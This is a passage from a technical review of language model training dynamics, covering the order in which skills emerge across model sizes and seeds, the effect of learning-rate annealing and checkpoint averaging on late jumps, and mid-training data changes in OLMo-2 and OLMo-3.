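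### One order for 91 tasks

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests whether models of different sizes learn skills in the same order. It uses 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word or naming a capital city, and 38 composite tasks, most of which chain simple ones together. For example, to turn "run" into "RUNNING", a model has to add "-ing" and then capitalize the word. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one.

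The models have 410M to 13B parameters and come from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families. There are nine models according to the text, but the main correlation table has ten because it also includes Pythia-2.8B.

Copying came first in all the models, along with simple coreference, such as working out that "she" refers to Alice. Next came changing letters to upper or lower case, then word forms such as plurals, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Multistep arithmetic and other difficult reasoning came last, if at all.

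To compare two models, the researchers ranked the tasks by emergence point, with a fixed threshold of 80% accuracy, and correlated the two rankings. Without ties, this rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's two ranks. If two models learn five tasks in the same order except that two neighbouring tasks swap places, ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Over the 45 pairs of models, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.81 means that about four in five pairs of tasks come in the same order in both models.

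| Pair of models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B | 0.93 |
| OLMo-2 1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.92 |
| Amber (7B) and Crystal (7B) | 0.87 |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B | 0.79 |
| OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B | 0.72 |
| Pythia-410M and OLMo-2 13B | 0.64 |

Model size seems to affect the order in which skills are learned more than model family does. OLMo-2 1B learns skills in an order closer to that of Pythia-1.4B, which trained on different text, than to that of OLMo-2 13B. The orders for Amber and Crystal are also similar, although Crystal's training data is weighted towards code.

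However, models of similar ability also tend to fail at the same tasks, which raises the correlation because all the tasks a model never learns tie for last place. Suppose two models learn the same five tasks out of ten, in exactly opposite orders, and never learn the other five. Their rank correlation is still 0.72, because the same five tasks tie for last in both. The reported correlations therefore partly measure whether two models can do the same tasks at all.

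### Why relative thresholds give a different answer

The researchers repeated the analysis for the 36 pairs of nine models with other definitions of emergence:

| Emergence point | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

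Requiring three checkpoints in a row hardly changed the correlations. This is reassuring because some of the tests are so short that a model can score high by chance. On a ten-question test, a model whose true accuracy is 60% scores above 80% about once in 20 attempts.

Relative thresholds do worse because they give a date even to tasks that a model can't do. If a model's best score for writing plurals backwards is 4%, it reaches half that score with about three right answers on a 165-word test, so the date depends largely on luck. With a fixed threshold of 80%, the task would tie for last place, as it probably would for other weak models.

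The individual pairs fit this explanation. At half of the best score, the correlation is 0.87 between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, but only 0.09 between Pythia-1.4B and the much stronger OLMo-2 13B. A fixed threshold is better for determining when a model can do a task. But part of its advantage comes from the ties, so 0.81 probably overstates how well the models agree on the order of the tasks they do learn.

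The checkpoints may also be further apart than the roughly 20 billion tokens the study reports. The study samples about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens, which would put them about 50 billion tokens apart if evenly spaced. Pythia's runs end at 300 billion tokens, so its checkpoints would be about 15 billion apart. Either spacing is too wide to show whether a skill appeared suddenly.

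### When the whole comes before its parts

If a composite task needs its parts, it should not emerge before them. This held in 54 of the 76 cases the study counts. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in three it emerged before both.

All three exceptions involve giving the first letter of something. The simple task may be harder than the composites, because its example asks for the first letter of "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words. Composites can also allow shortcuts, as when a model gives the first letter of the French for "important" by copying the "i" from the English word without translating it. The exceptions are therefore weak evidence that models learn combinations before their parts, but they do show that a task's design is an imperfect guide to what a model has to learn.

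The researchers also tried to predict the learning curve of each of 26 composite tasks without using that task's scores. For each task, they averaged the model's activations on prompts it answered correctly, then predicted the curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variance on average, depending on the model. Some of these tasks have close relatives, which makes prediction easier. For example, one task is to translate from French and capitalize the result, and another is to do the same from Spanish. When the researchers used only the simple tasks to make predictions, the average error rose in every model.

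### Ten runs at each size

Each model in that study comes from a single run. PolyPythias has ten seeds at each of five sizes, so it can show how much depends on chance. On the benchmarks these small models can do at all, van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy began to rise around step 1,000 at every size. They call steps 1,000 to 10,000 the initial learning phase and steps 10,000 to 100,000 the "critical" phase. The name "critical" is a little misleading, since many of their measures improve fastest in the initial phase. After step 10,000, accuracy even dropped for a while at every size except 410M.

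Gender agreement starts earlier, between steps 100 and 1,000, when the models begin to assign higher probability to sentences like "Anna hurt herself" than to "Anna hurt himself". At about the same time, they shift suddenly towards male words on a separate test of bias, so a general bias towards some words may account for part of the early change.

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes to read seven kinds of linguistic information from the models' activations, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. The curves for different model sizes had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the measure. These figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because almost any two curves that rise and then level off are highly correlated. Models of all sizes were also trained with the same batch size and warm-up. One measure, how far the probes' directions shift between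 checkpoints, peaks around step 2,000, soon after the warm-up ends. The common timing may therefore come partly from the training setup.

Similar scores can hide different answers. To compare seeds, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement between seeds, measured by kappa, peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000 and fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, a kappa of 0.7 means that two runs choose the same option 77.5% of the time, and 0.5 means 62.5%. After step 10,000, agreement between seeds stayed at about 0.5, while each run's agreement with its own final answers kept rising.

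Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurs because all the runs start with the same wrong answers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, support a version of this idea. They compared five seeds at each size by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions,

D = Σ p(w) log (p(w) / q(w)),

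where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that two runs give to word w. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The runs became much more alike between steps 16 and 256, as they learned word frequencies, then much less alike until about step 2,000. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest never did.

The runs' predictions diverged even as every run got better at predicting text. Suppose two runs have learned only word frequencies, so their predictions are the same everywhere. If one then learns which word follows "wooden" and the other learns which word follows "Prime", both improve, but their predictions now differ after both words. The runs' predictions are most alike at step 256, while agreement between their answers, measured by kappa, peaks around step 1,000, so word frequencies may not fully explain that peak.

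In two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, the loss spiked during training and the final accuracy was unusually low. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that these runs' final predictions were also much further than usual from those of the other seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues detected the same two runs by sorting checkpoints into five states, using statistics such as the size and spread of the weights. Both runs left the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell. The method doesn't yet provide an early warning, because predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

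All ten 160M runs first changed state at step 2,000, but the timing varied more at 410M. Even without the two outliers, the 410M runs first changed state at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22,600 steps.

### Comparing models at equal loss

Models of different sizes learn some of the earliest skills at the most similar token counts, as with copying in the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied. On many other skills, larger models are ahead after training on the same amount of text, and loss may be a better guide than token count to when a model learns them.

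In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared checkpoints of Meta's OPT models at six sizes, from 125M to 175B parameters. They gave the models 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two solved examples in each prompt. Models of different sizes had similar average accuracy when their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was equal. Larger models did better after training on the same number of tokens. When the amount of training computation was the same, smaller models did better, except for the 125M model.

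The models also made similar predictions for individual tokens at equal perplexity. After the first tenth of its training, the 1.3B model kept getting worse at predicting certain tokens. Larger models also got worse at these tokens but later improved, so the 1.3B model's final state resembles a stage that larger models pass through.

Accuracy on six BIG-Bench tasks rises suddenly between finished models of different sizes. Average accuracy on these tasks rose strongly once perplexity fell below 8, but Xia and colleagues found that it grew smoothly across the checkpoints of each run. A jump between two finished models is therefore poor evidence of a jump during training.

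*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports a similar result for models with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters. On each of 12 English and Chinese tests, accuracy plotted against loss followed the same curve at all three sizes. On four of the tests, including exam questions and mathematical word problems, all the models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

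Both studies use the same training data and tokenizer for every model in a family. This is necessary because a tokenizer that splits text into longer tokens usually gives a higher loss per token, even if the model predicts the text equally well. A loss threshold of 2.2 therefore can't be applied to another family.

Models with the same architecture, tokenizer and English training text can reach nearly the same loss but differ in skill. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained 254M-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of English, one of them after first training it on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic. That model's final perplexity was only 1% lower than that of the model trained on English alone (11.07 against 11.18), but it averaged 87% on 17 of the 91 tasks, compared with 77%. It also reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of English.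 The gap may be somewhat inflated, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model first trained on symbolic data had reached 80%. Still, the result is good evidence that loss reliably tracks skill only across models that train in similar ways.

### Seeds that succeed and seeds that fail

Whether a model learns a skill at all can also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes an experiment that trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "The dog that can swim will bark" is "Will the dog that can swim bark?", which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead would produce "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The questions in the training text fitted both rules, but the two rules gave different answers on the test sentences.

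Among 80 six-layer models, most scored 100% on the test and some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently. The extra layers made the models more consistent, but the seed still determined which rule they followed.

A second experiment used 200 random seeds at each size. It trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. If the chance of success is 40% at one size and 60% at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, which looks like a sudden gain from scale. The researcher also has a 16% chance of seeing the reverse.

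The researchers saw a similar split in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output layer in 80 different ways, then trained each version further on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored close to 0% because they couldn't give answers in the right format, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Under the same conditions, Qwen2.5-1.5B always scored around 25% or higher. The 80 runs shared most of their initial weights, so they are only a partial substitute for separate pretraining runs.

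The runs' overall training losses formed a single cluster, but their losses on exam questions did not. Two runs can therefore have nearly the same overall loss when only one of them has the skill. This limits what we can infer about any one skill from a model's overall loss, but it doesn't contradict the results of Xia and colleagues, who averaged over 74 tasks.

### How a stable order can include random timing

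In Pythia models of 14M to 410M parameters, Baherwani and colleagues found that the step at which a model first answered a single prompt correctly varied greatly between seeds. This does not necessarily contradict the shared order for 91 tasks in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, which measured when models of 410M parameters and above reached 80% accuracy on a whole task, usually one with many questions.

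Three invented runs show how both results can hold. Each run faces five copying prompts and five sums, and the numbers are the steps, in thousands, at which it first solves each prompt for good:

| Run and skill | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Four of five solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, copying | 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| A, sums | 7 | 30 | 18 | 25 | 12 | 25 |
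| B, copying | 11 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| B, sums | 26 | 10 | 33 | 15 | 20 | 26 |
| C, copying | 5 | 4 | 14 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| C, sums | 16 | 24 | 9 | 28 | 22 | 24 |

Run A starts solving the first copying prompt at step 2,000, and run B at step 11,000. In a test of only that prompt and the second sum, copying would appear to come before addition in run A and after it in run B. But all three runs reach 80% on copying between steps 6,000 and 8,000, and on sums between steps 24,000 and 26,000.

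Averaging helps here because luck affects each prompt separately. If luck affected the whole skill, as it did for the models that learned the wrong rule for questions, adding more prompts would not reduce the differences between runs. For example, a fourth run that never learned to add would fail whether the test had five sums or 500.

Larger models probably fail in this way less often, at least on simple tasks such as Baherwani and colleagues' copying prompt. This may be one reason the order looks so stable in models of 410M parameters and above. But *What do Language Models Learn and When?* has only one run per model, so it can't separate the effect of the seed from the effects of size or training text. Evanson and colleagues could isolate the seed's effect on the order of learning grammar because their GPT-2 models differed only in seed, and the orders still agreed fairly well. Testing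 the 91 tasks on the ten seeds of Pythia-410M would show how much their order depends on chance.

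## Can a late jump come from lowering the learning rate?

Besides model size and seed, the learning rate affects when a skill seems to appear. Developers usually lower it towards zero near the end of a run, which they call annealing. The loss often falls sharply at that point and benchmark scores rise, even if the training text stays the same.

### Why smaller updates lower the loss

Each batch is a small sample of the training text, so the direction in which it moves the weights is partly random. Suppose a model has a single weight, x, and its loss is hx²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The larger h is, the more steeply the loss rises on either side. The true slope is hx, but each batch gives hx plus random noise with variance s². With a learning rate of r, one step changes x to

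(1 − rh)x − r × noise.

The first part pulls x towards 0, and the second part knocks it away again. In the long run, the two effects balance, so the average value of x², called V here, is the same before and after a step:

V = (1 − rh)²V + r²s², which gives V = rs² / (h(2 − rh)).

The average loss is hV/2, or

rs² / (2(2 − rh)),

which is about rs²/4 when rh is small. More training at the same rate can't remove this excess. With h = 1 and s² = 1, it is 0.056 at a rate of 0.2 and 0.005 at a rate of 0.02, so a tenfold lower rate removes about nine tenths of it.

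The steepness h barely affects the size of the excess but does affect how quickly it disappears. After the rate drops from 0.2 to 0.02, a steep direction with h = 1 loses 98% of the difference between the two levels within 100 steps, while a flat direction with h = 0.01 loses 4%. The sudden fall in loss therefore comes from the steep directions. A low rate from the start would avoid the excess, but it would slow progress along flat directions, where the model may still have far to go.

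A larger batch also reduces the noise, because random errors partly cancel out. If noise keeps the loss up, enlarging the batch should work as well as lowering the rate. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) tested this by either dividing the rate by 16 or multiplying the batch size by 16 at the same point in training. The loss curves were nearly identical, and dividing the rate by four while multiplying the batch size by four gave the same result. This is good evidence for the noise explanation, because a larger batch would not have fixed the problem if each step were simply too long and overshot the bottom.

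### A river between steep hillsides

A real model has billions of weights, and its loss is steep in some directions and flat in others. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a river at the bottom of a steep valley. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the hillsides while moving quickly downstream. When the rate falls, they settle near the river, and the loss then reflects their progress downstream. The paper proves that the excess loss from bouncing is proportional to the learning rate, as in the one-weight example, but only for a simplified valley with a straight river.

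They also looked for the valley in a 124M GPT-2 model. After 20 billion tokens, they continued training at a constant learning rate for another 5 billion, and annealed a copy over the same number of tokens. They measured the loss at points on the straight line between the weights at the start and end of each stretch. The loss dipped in the middle of the constant-rate line, as it would between two points on opposite sides of a valley, but fell smoothly along the annealed line.

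Wen and colleagues' theory also suggests which predictions annealing should improve. After "I am", many words could follow, and the model has to learn the right probability for each. They think uncertain predictions like this create the steep directions, while facts with one right answer lie along the river. To test this, they trained GPT-2 further on the names of people in invented cities. In some cities nearly everyone had the same name, and in others the names varied. Annealing helped most where names varied (correlation 0.388), and the constant rate did slightly better where they hardly varied. If ordinary pretraining works the same way, annealing should improve a model's probabilities more than its knowledge of facts, but one artificial task is weak evidence for that.

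The sharp drop also occurs outside transformers. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) found the same pattern in a convolutional network, an older design often used for images.

### Two schedules

The formula for Pythia's cosine schedule is

r(t) = r_min + (r_max − r_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2,

where t is the number of steps since the warm-up and T is the number from the warm-up to the end of the run. Since r_min is a tenth of the peak, the rate at a few of Pythia's checkpoints is:

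| Step | Learning rate, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 96% |
| 50,000 | 76% |
| 72,000 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 29% |
| 143,000 | 10% |

If EleutherAI had planned a run of 72,000 steps, the learning rate would have fallen to 10% of its peak by the last step. Pythia's checkpoint at step 72,000 has a rate 5.5 times as high, and so roughly 5.5 times as much excess loss from noise. It therefore performs worse than the final checkpoint of a 72,000-step run would. Pythia's learning rate also falls fastest around the middle of the run, so lowering it may account for part of any improvement there, but that effect would be spread over tens of thousands of steps.

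Many newer models use a warmup–stable–decay (WSD) schedule instead. The learning rate stays at its peak for most of the run and falls only at the end, so the effect of annealing is concentrated in a short period. Developers don't have to fix the length of the run in advance, because they can anneal a copy whenever they need a finished model and continue the main run.

The late drop in loss in a WSD run may only bring it level with runs that use other schedules. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared three schedules and found that the loss under WSD was higher during the constant phase, then fell rapidly. All three schedules finished with essentially the same loss and similar benchmark scores.

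Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, measured how much a checkpoint from the middle of a run can mislead. They trained 1B models for 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with complete schedules, and compared them with checkpoints at the same token counts from a run of 160 billion. They also trained each model further on the same 100,000 solved mathematics problems:

| Model | Average on multiple-choice tests | Easiest MATH problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, after further training |
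|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, completed run | 46.4% | 17.9% |
| 20 billion tokens, mid-run checkpoint | 46.1% | 11.4% |
| 40 billion tokens, completed run | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| 40 billion tokens, mid-run checkpoint | 49.1% | 9.4% |

The difference is tiny before the further training and large afterwards. Annealing may not be the only cause, since Qi and colleagues point out that the completed runs also differed in how much data they repeated. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about further training. So it is still unclear whether annealing helps or hurts a model that will be trained further.

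### How large is the drop?

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, found a formula that predicts the loss at every step of a run from its learning rates:

L = L₀ + A × S₁^−α − C × S₂.

S₁ is the sum of all the learning rates so far, which roughly measures how far the weights have travelled. S₂ measures annealing. It is the sum, over all steps so far, of

mᵢ = 0.999mᵢ₋₁ + (rᵢ₋₁ − rᵢ),

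where rᵢ is the rate at step i. The 0.999 makes the effect of each reduction build up over the following few thousand steps, because Tissue and colleagues noticed that the loss reacts to the rate with a delay.

For a model with 594 million parameters, they estimated L = 2.628 + 0.429 × S₁^−0.550 − 0.411 × S₂. Suppose the rate is 0.0002 for 50,000 steps. The formula then gives:

| Point in training | Loss |
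|---|---|
| Step 50,000 | 2.749 |
| Step 60,000, at the same constant rate | 2.737 |
| Step 60,000, after lowering the rate steadily to zero | 2.669 |

Annealing makes the loss fall about seven times as much over the last 10,000 steps as keeping the learning rate constant. At a constant rate, the model would need about 360,000 steps to reach 2.669, if the formula held for that long. Tissue and colleagues estimated the formula's constants from runs of 20,000 steps, then predicted the loss in runs of 60,000 steps under other schedules. Their average error was about 0.2%, or around 0.005, which is far smaller than the drop in this example.

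Annealing lowers the final loss in the example by 2.5%. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found an almost constant reduction of 2.45% in models that generate text by gradually restoring a corrupted passage. A constant reduction would let researchers compare checkpoints without annealing them. However, Tissue and colleagues found that annealing helps larger models more, and *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) found the same for ordinary text, though not for image captions. Checkpoints that still have a high learning rate may therefore understate the performance of large models more than that of small ones.

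Comparisons between runs with different peak learning rates can also mislead. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), the lowest rate tested always looked best before annealing, but the best combination of rate and batch size changed afterwards. Pythia models of different sizes have different peak rates, so this could affect comparisons between them.

### Do benchmark scores jump too?

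The clearest evidence comes from *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, in which Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model at a constant learning rate. They also annealed three copies of it, lowering the rate over 100,000 steps (about 210 billion tokens) on the same mixture of text. The copies finished at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. The main run improved steadily, but each copy's scores rose rapidly once its rate began to fall. Because this happened at three different points in training, the lower rate is almost certainly the cause.

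A later anneal, after about 10 trillion tokens, raised scores sharply again. The gains were especially large on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and on a group of hard BIG-Bench tasks where the model writes out its working. These tasks take several steps, so a small gain in accuracy on each step can produce a much larger gain on the whole task. The training text included GSM8K problems throughout, so familiarity with their format may also have helped.

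A lower loss doesn't always bring better benchmark scores. *Don't Pay Attention* (2025) trained an attention-free model on 10 billion tokens. A constant learning rate gave a higher loss than a cosine schedule (3.308 against 3.218) but better scores, though the run was short and the difference in scores was small.

Annealing can also shift an emergence point. If a model's accuracy on a task has risen slowly to 78% and annealing adds four points, the model passes an 80% threshold just after the learning rate begins to fall. It would seem to acquire the skill late and suddenly, although it already got most examples right. Many developers change the training text at the same time, which makes the cause of such a jump harder to identify.

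### Annealing a copy of each checkpoint

Researchers can make checkpoints more comparable by annealing a copy of each one before testing it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with a 1B OLMo-2 model trained on 200 billion tokens. They annealed copies at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, using 5 billion tokens each time.

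The 14 anneals used 70 billion tokens, equal to 35% of the main run. Annealing all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model the same way would take 770 billion tokens, more than twice as many as the original training. In the OpenEuroLLM study, where each anneal covered the last 20% of a run's tokens, annealing used nearly 79% of the total compute.

Annealing is also training, so a copy may acquire a skill that the original checkpoint lacked. This matters most early in the run, because 5 billion tokens of annealing is half of the 10 billion at Shen and colleagues' first checkpoint but only 2.5% of the 200 billion at their last. According to Tissue and colleagues' formula, annealing should usually take up 10% to 20% of a run, so a fixed 5 billion is probably too long for the first copy and too short for the last. Shen and colleagues also changed the text, from a main mixture of 70% mathematics and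 30% Dolma3, a general collection, to Dolma3 for annealing.

The result also depends on how the anneal is done. Wen and colleagues found that starting an anneal just after a sudden spike in the loss could leave the final loss 0.01 to 0.02 higher. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) annealed the same model repeatedly on text in different orders. How similar the resulting models were depended on how quickly the rate fell at each stage. A skill close to the threshold could therefore appear after one anneal of a checkpoint but not after another.

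Continuing the main run from the annealed model takes less compute than discarding that model. Wen and colleagues did this with models of 0.1B to 1.2B parameters, raising the learning rate again after each anneal. At 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, the loss was within 0.006 of the loss from separate cosine runs planned for those lengths.

### Averaging nearby checkpoints

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints can imitate annealing without extra training. If the weights bounce from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, their average lies nearer the bottom. In the one-weight example, averaging four independent positions cuts the excess loss to a quarter.

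Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show how this relates to a falling learning rate. Let A, B, C and D be the weights at four successive checkpoints. Their average is

(A + B + C + D)/4 = A + ¾(B − A) + ½(C − B) + ¼(D − C).

The average keeps three quarters of the first movement, half of the second and a quarter of the third, much as if the learning rate had fallen steadily. The match is only approximate, because a lower rate would have produced different weights after the first step, and therefore different later updates.

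Averaging checkpoints works well in large models late in training. At 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens into a 16B model's run, Tian and colleagues averaged four checkpoints from the previous 100 billion tokens. The averaged models scored about as well as real anneals of 100 billion tokens started at the same points. In another test, a single checkpoint had a mean score of 60.3% across their benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for two checkpoints averaged together and 63.8% for eight.

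NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a similar gain in a 120B model. While the learning rate was constant, averaged checkpoints scored two to four points higher than single ones across 12 benchmarks. The gap nearly closed as the rate fell over the last 5 trillion tokens, which supports the idea that averaging and annealing remove the same noise. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because NVIDIA tried three averages each time and kept the best. NVIDIA estimates that averaging could replace test anneals that would use about 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of pretraining.

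The main drawback of averaging is storage, since it requires several checkpoints saved close together. The results can also differ from those of real annealing. In one comparison by Tian and colleagues, the averaged model had a higher loss than the annealed one (0.697 against 0.675) but scored 1.3 points higher on benchmarks.

Averaging is less suitable for finding when early skills appeared. Four neighbouring Pythia checkpoints span 3,000 steps for most of the run, so an average can combine models from before and after a skill appeared. Around step 1,000, when Pythia's internal features change direction sharply, the average could be unlike any stage of the real run. Averaging also helps less near the end of a cosine schedule. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that averages from a long run performed much like runs with shorter schedules, but that the benefit shrank as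 the learning rate approached zero.

Researchers who train their own models can avoid the problem by never lowering the learning rate. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) kept it constant from the first step so that checkpoints within a run would be comparable. This keeps the loss higher throughout than it would be after annealing, but it rules out a change in the learning rate as the cause of a late jump.

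## Can a late jump come from new data near the end of training?

Developers often switch to new training text just as they begin to lower the learning rate. OLMo-2 7B solved 24% of GSM8K problems at the end of its main pretraining and 67.5% after mid-training on text with far more mathematics. Each mid-training run used 50 billion tokens, about 1.3% of what the model had already processed. A researcher who tested only these two checkpoints couldn't tell whether the jump came from the new text, the lower learning rate or both.

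### Mid-training in OLMo-2 and OLMo-3

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 95% of the text in the main stage of OLMo 2's training came from the web. During that stage, the 7B model's learning rate fell along a cosine curve to about a fifth of its peak. When mid-training began, Ai2 started lowering the rate in a straight line to zero and switched the data to Dolmino, a mixture of web pages filtered for quality, academic papers, encyclopedias, questions with answers, and mathematics.

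Specialized mathematical sources made up about 0.6% of the main stage. They make up 20.8% of the 50-billion-token sample of Dolmino, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). About 6.5 billion of the 10.7 billion tokens of mathematical text are rewritten versions of synthetic GSM8K-like problems. This text also includes GSM8K's training problems, but not its test problems.

The final 7B model is an average of its three reshuffled mid-training runs. For the 13B and 32B models, Ai2 averaged three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. The final 1B model comes from a single run of 50 billion. These are the scores before and after:

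| Test | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.3 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 56.2 → 78.8 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 26.9 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 72.9 → 74.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 50.1 → 54.7 | 74.6 → 78.0 | 80.3 → 81.9 | 85.4 → 88.0 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 25.1 → 34.0 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 57.2 → 74.3 |
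| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 67.5 → 69.5 | 81.3 → 83.8 | 84.8 → 86.4 | 84.2 → 89.7 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 67.8 → 66.5 | 75.8 → 77.2 | 79.4 → 81.5 | 82.4 → 83.0 |

Mathematics improved far more than language did. Averaging the runs may account for a little of the gain in the three larger models, since it consistently improved on the individual runs.

Ai2 mid-trained OLMo-3 on 100 billion tokens of a broader mixture, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). About 27% was web pages, 20% code, 19% mathematics, 14% questions with answers, 8% worked reasoning, 6% instructions with responses and 5% scientific documents. Ai2 ran this stage twice for the 32B model and averaged the two resulting models. The averaged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher on mathematics than the separate runs. Averaging didn't help the 7B model in early tests, so its mid-trained checkpoint comes from one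 run. Ai2 then trained both models on long documents in a further stage.

### Four copies of one checkpoint

To separate the effect of new data from that of a lower learning rate, a researcher can train four copies of one checkpoint for the same number of tokens. Two copies continue on the old data and two switch to the new data. Within each pair, one copy keeps a constant learning rate and the other anneals. Suppose they then score as follows on a math test:

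| | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 30% | 36% |
| New data | 50% | 52% |

Lowering the rate adds 6 points on the old data, and the new data adds 20 points at a constant rate. If the two effects were independent, the copy with both changes would score 56%. It scores 52%, so there is an interaction of

52 − 50 − 36 + 30 = −4 points.

This could happen if the learning rate falls so low that the model learns little from the final portion of the new text. A researcher who did not train the copy with new data and a constant rate would compare 52% with 36% and credit the data with 16 points. That is correct for a falling rate but understates the data's potential effect at a constant rate.

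The scoring can also create an interaction. Suppose that annealing raises a model's accuracy on each step of a calculation from 70% to 75%, new data raises it to 80%, and the two together raise it to 85%. These effects add up, with no interaction. But if errors are independent, accuracy on four-step problems is 24% with neither change, 32% with annealing, 41% with new data and 52% with both, which gives an interaction of about +4 points. The interaction is therefore worth calculating with a continuous score as well.

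### What Ai2's experiments show

Walsh and colleagues come close to filling three of the four cells. They took the 7B model after 4 trillion tokens and annealed copies of it on 50 billion tokens of different mixtures, including the old one:

| Text used for annealing | Average on multiple-choice tests | MMLU | 200 GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting checkpoint) | 69.6% | 59.8% | 28.5% |
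| The old mixture | 74.0% | 61.8% | 27.0% |
| Filtered web pages, code and reference works | 75.2% | 63.1% | 28.5% |
| Filtered web pages, reference works and instructions | 74.2% | 63.0% | 46.0% |
| Filtered web pages, reference works and mathematics | 75.7% | 62.3% | 52.0% |

The starting checkpoint can substitute for the copy trained on old data at a constant learning rate, because another 50 billion tokens would probably have changed it little. Annealing on the old mixture raised multiple-choice scores by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for the mathematical mixture. It also raised MMLU by 2.0 points (the paper's text misprints this as 20). It made no clear difference on GSM8K, where the drop of 1.5 points is well within the sampling error of a 200-question test. The new data was therefore necessary for the late jump in mathematics but not for most of the rise in multiple-choice scores.

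These runs can't show whether the new data would have worked as well at a constant rate, because Walsh and colleagues annealed every copy.

For OLMo-3, Ai2 ran smaller comparisons of the same kind, called microanneals. The standard version anneals one copy of a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and another copy on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. In a half-sized version, adding two sets of reasoning examples raised GSM8K accuracy from 18.4% to 26.8% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 55.2% to 53.7%. Changing the data late in training can therefore make one skill jump while another declines.

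### Changing only the data

An earlier experiment provides the best evidence that new data can cause a late jump without a change of schedule. In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained a 7B model on a trillion tokens. They then trained a copy from the 800-billion-token checkpoint, using a different mixture for the last 200 billion. They removed the least filtered web text, which had made up 34% of the mixture, and raised specialized sources from 7% to 35% and code from 22% to 35%.

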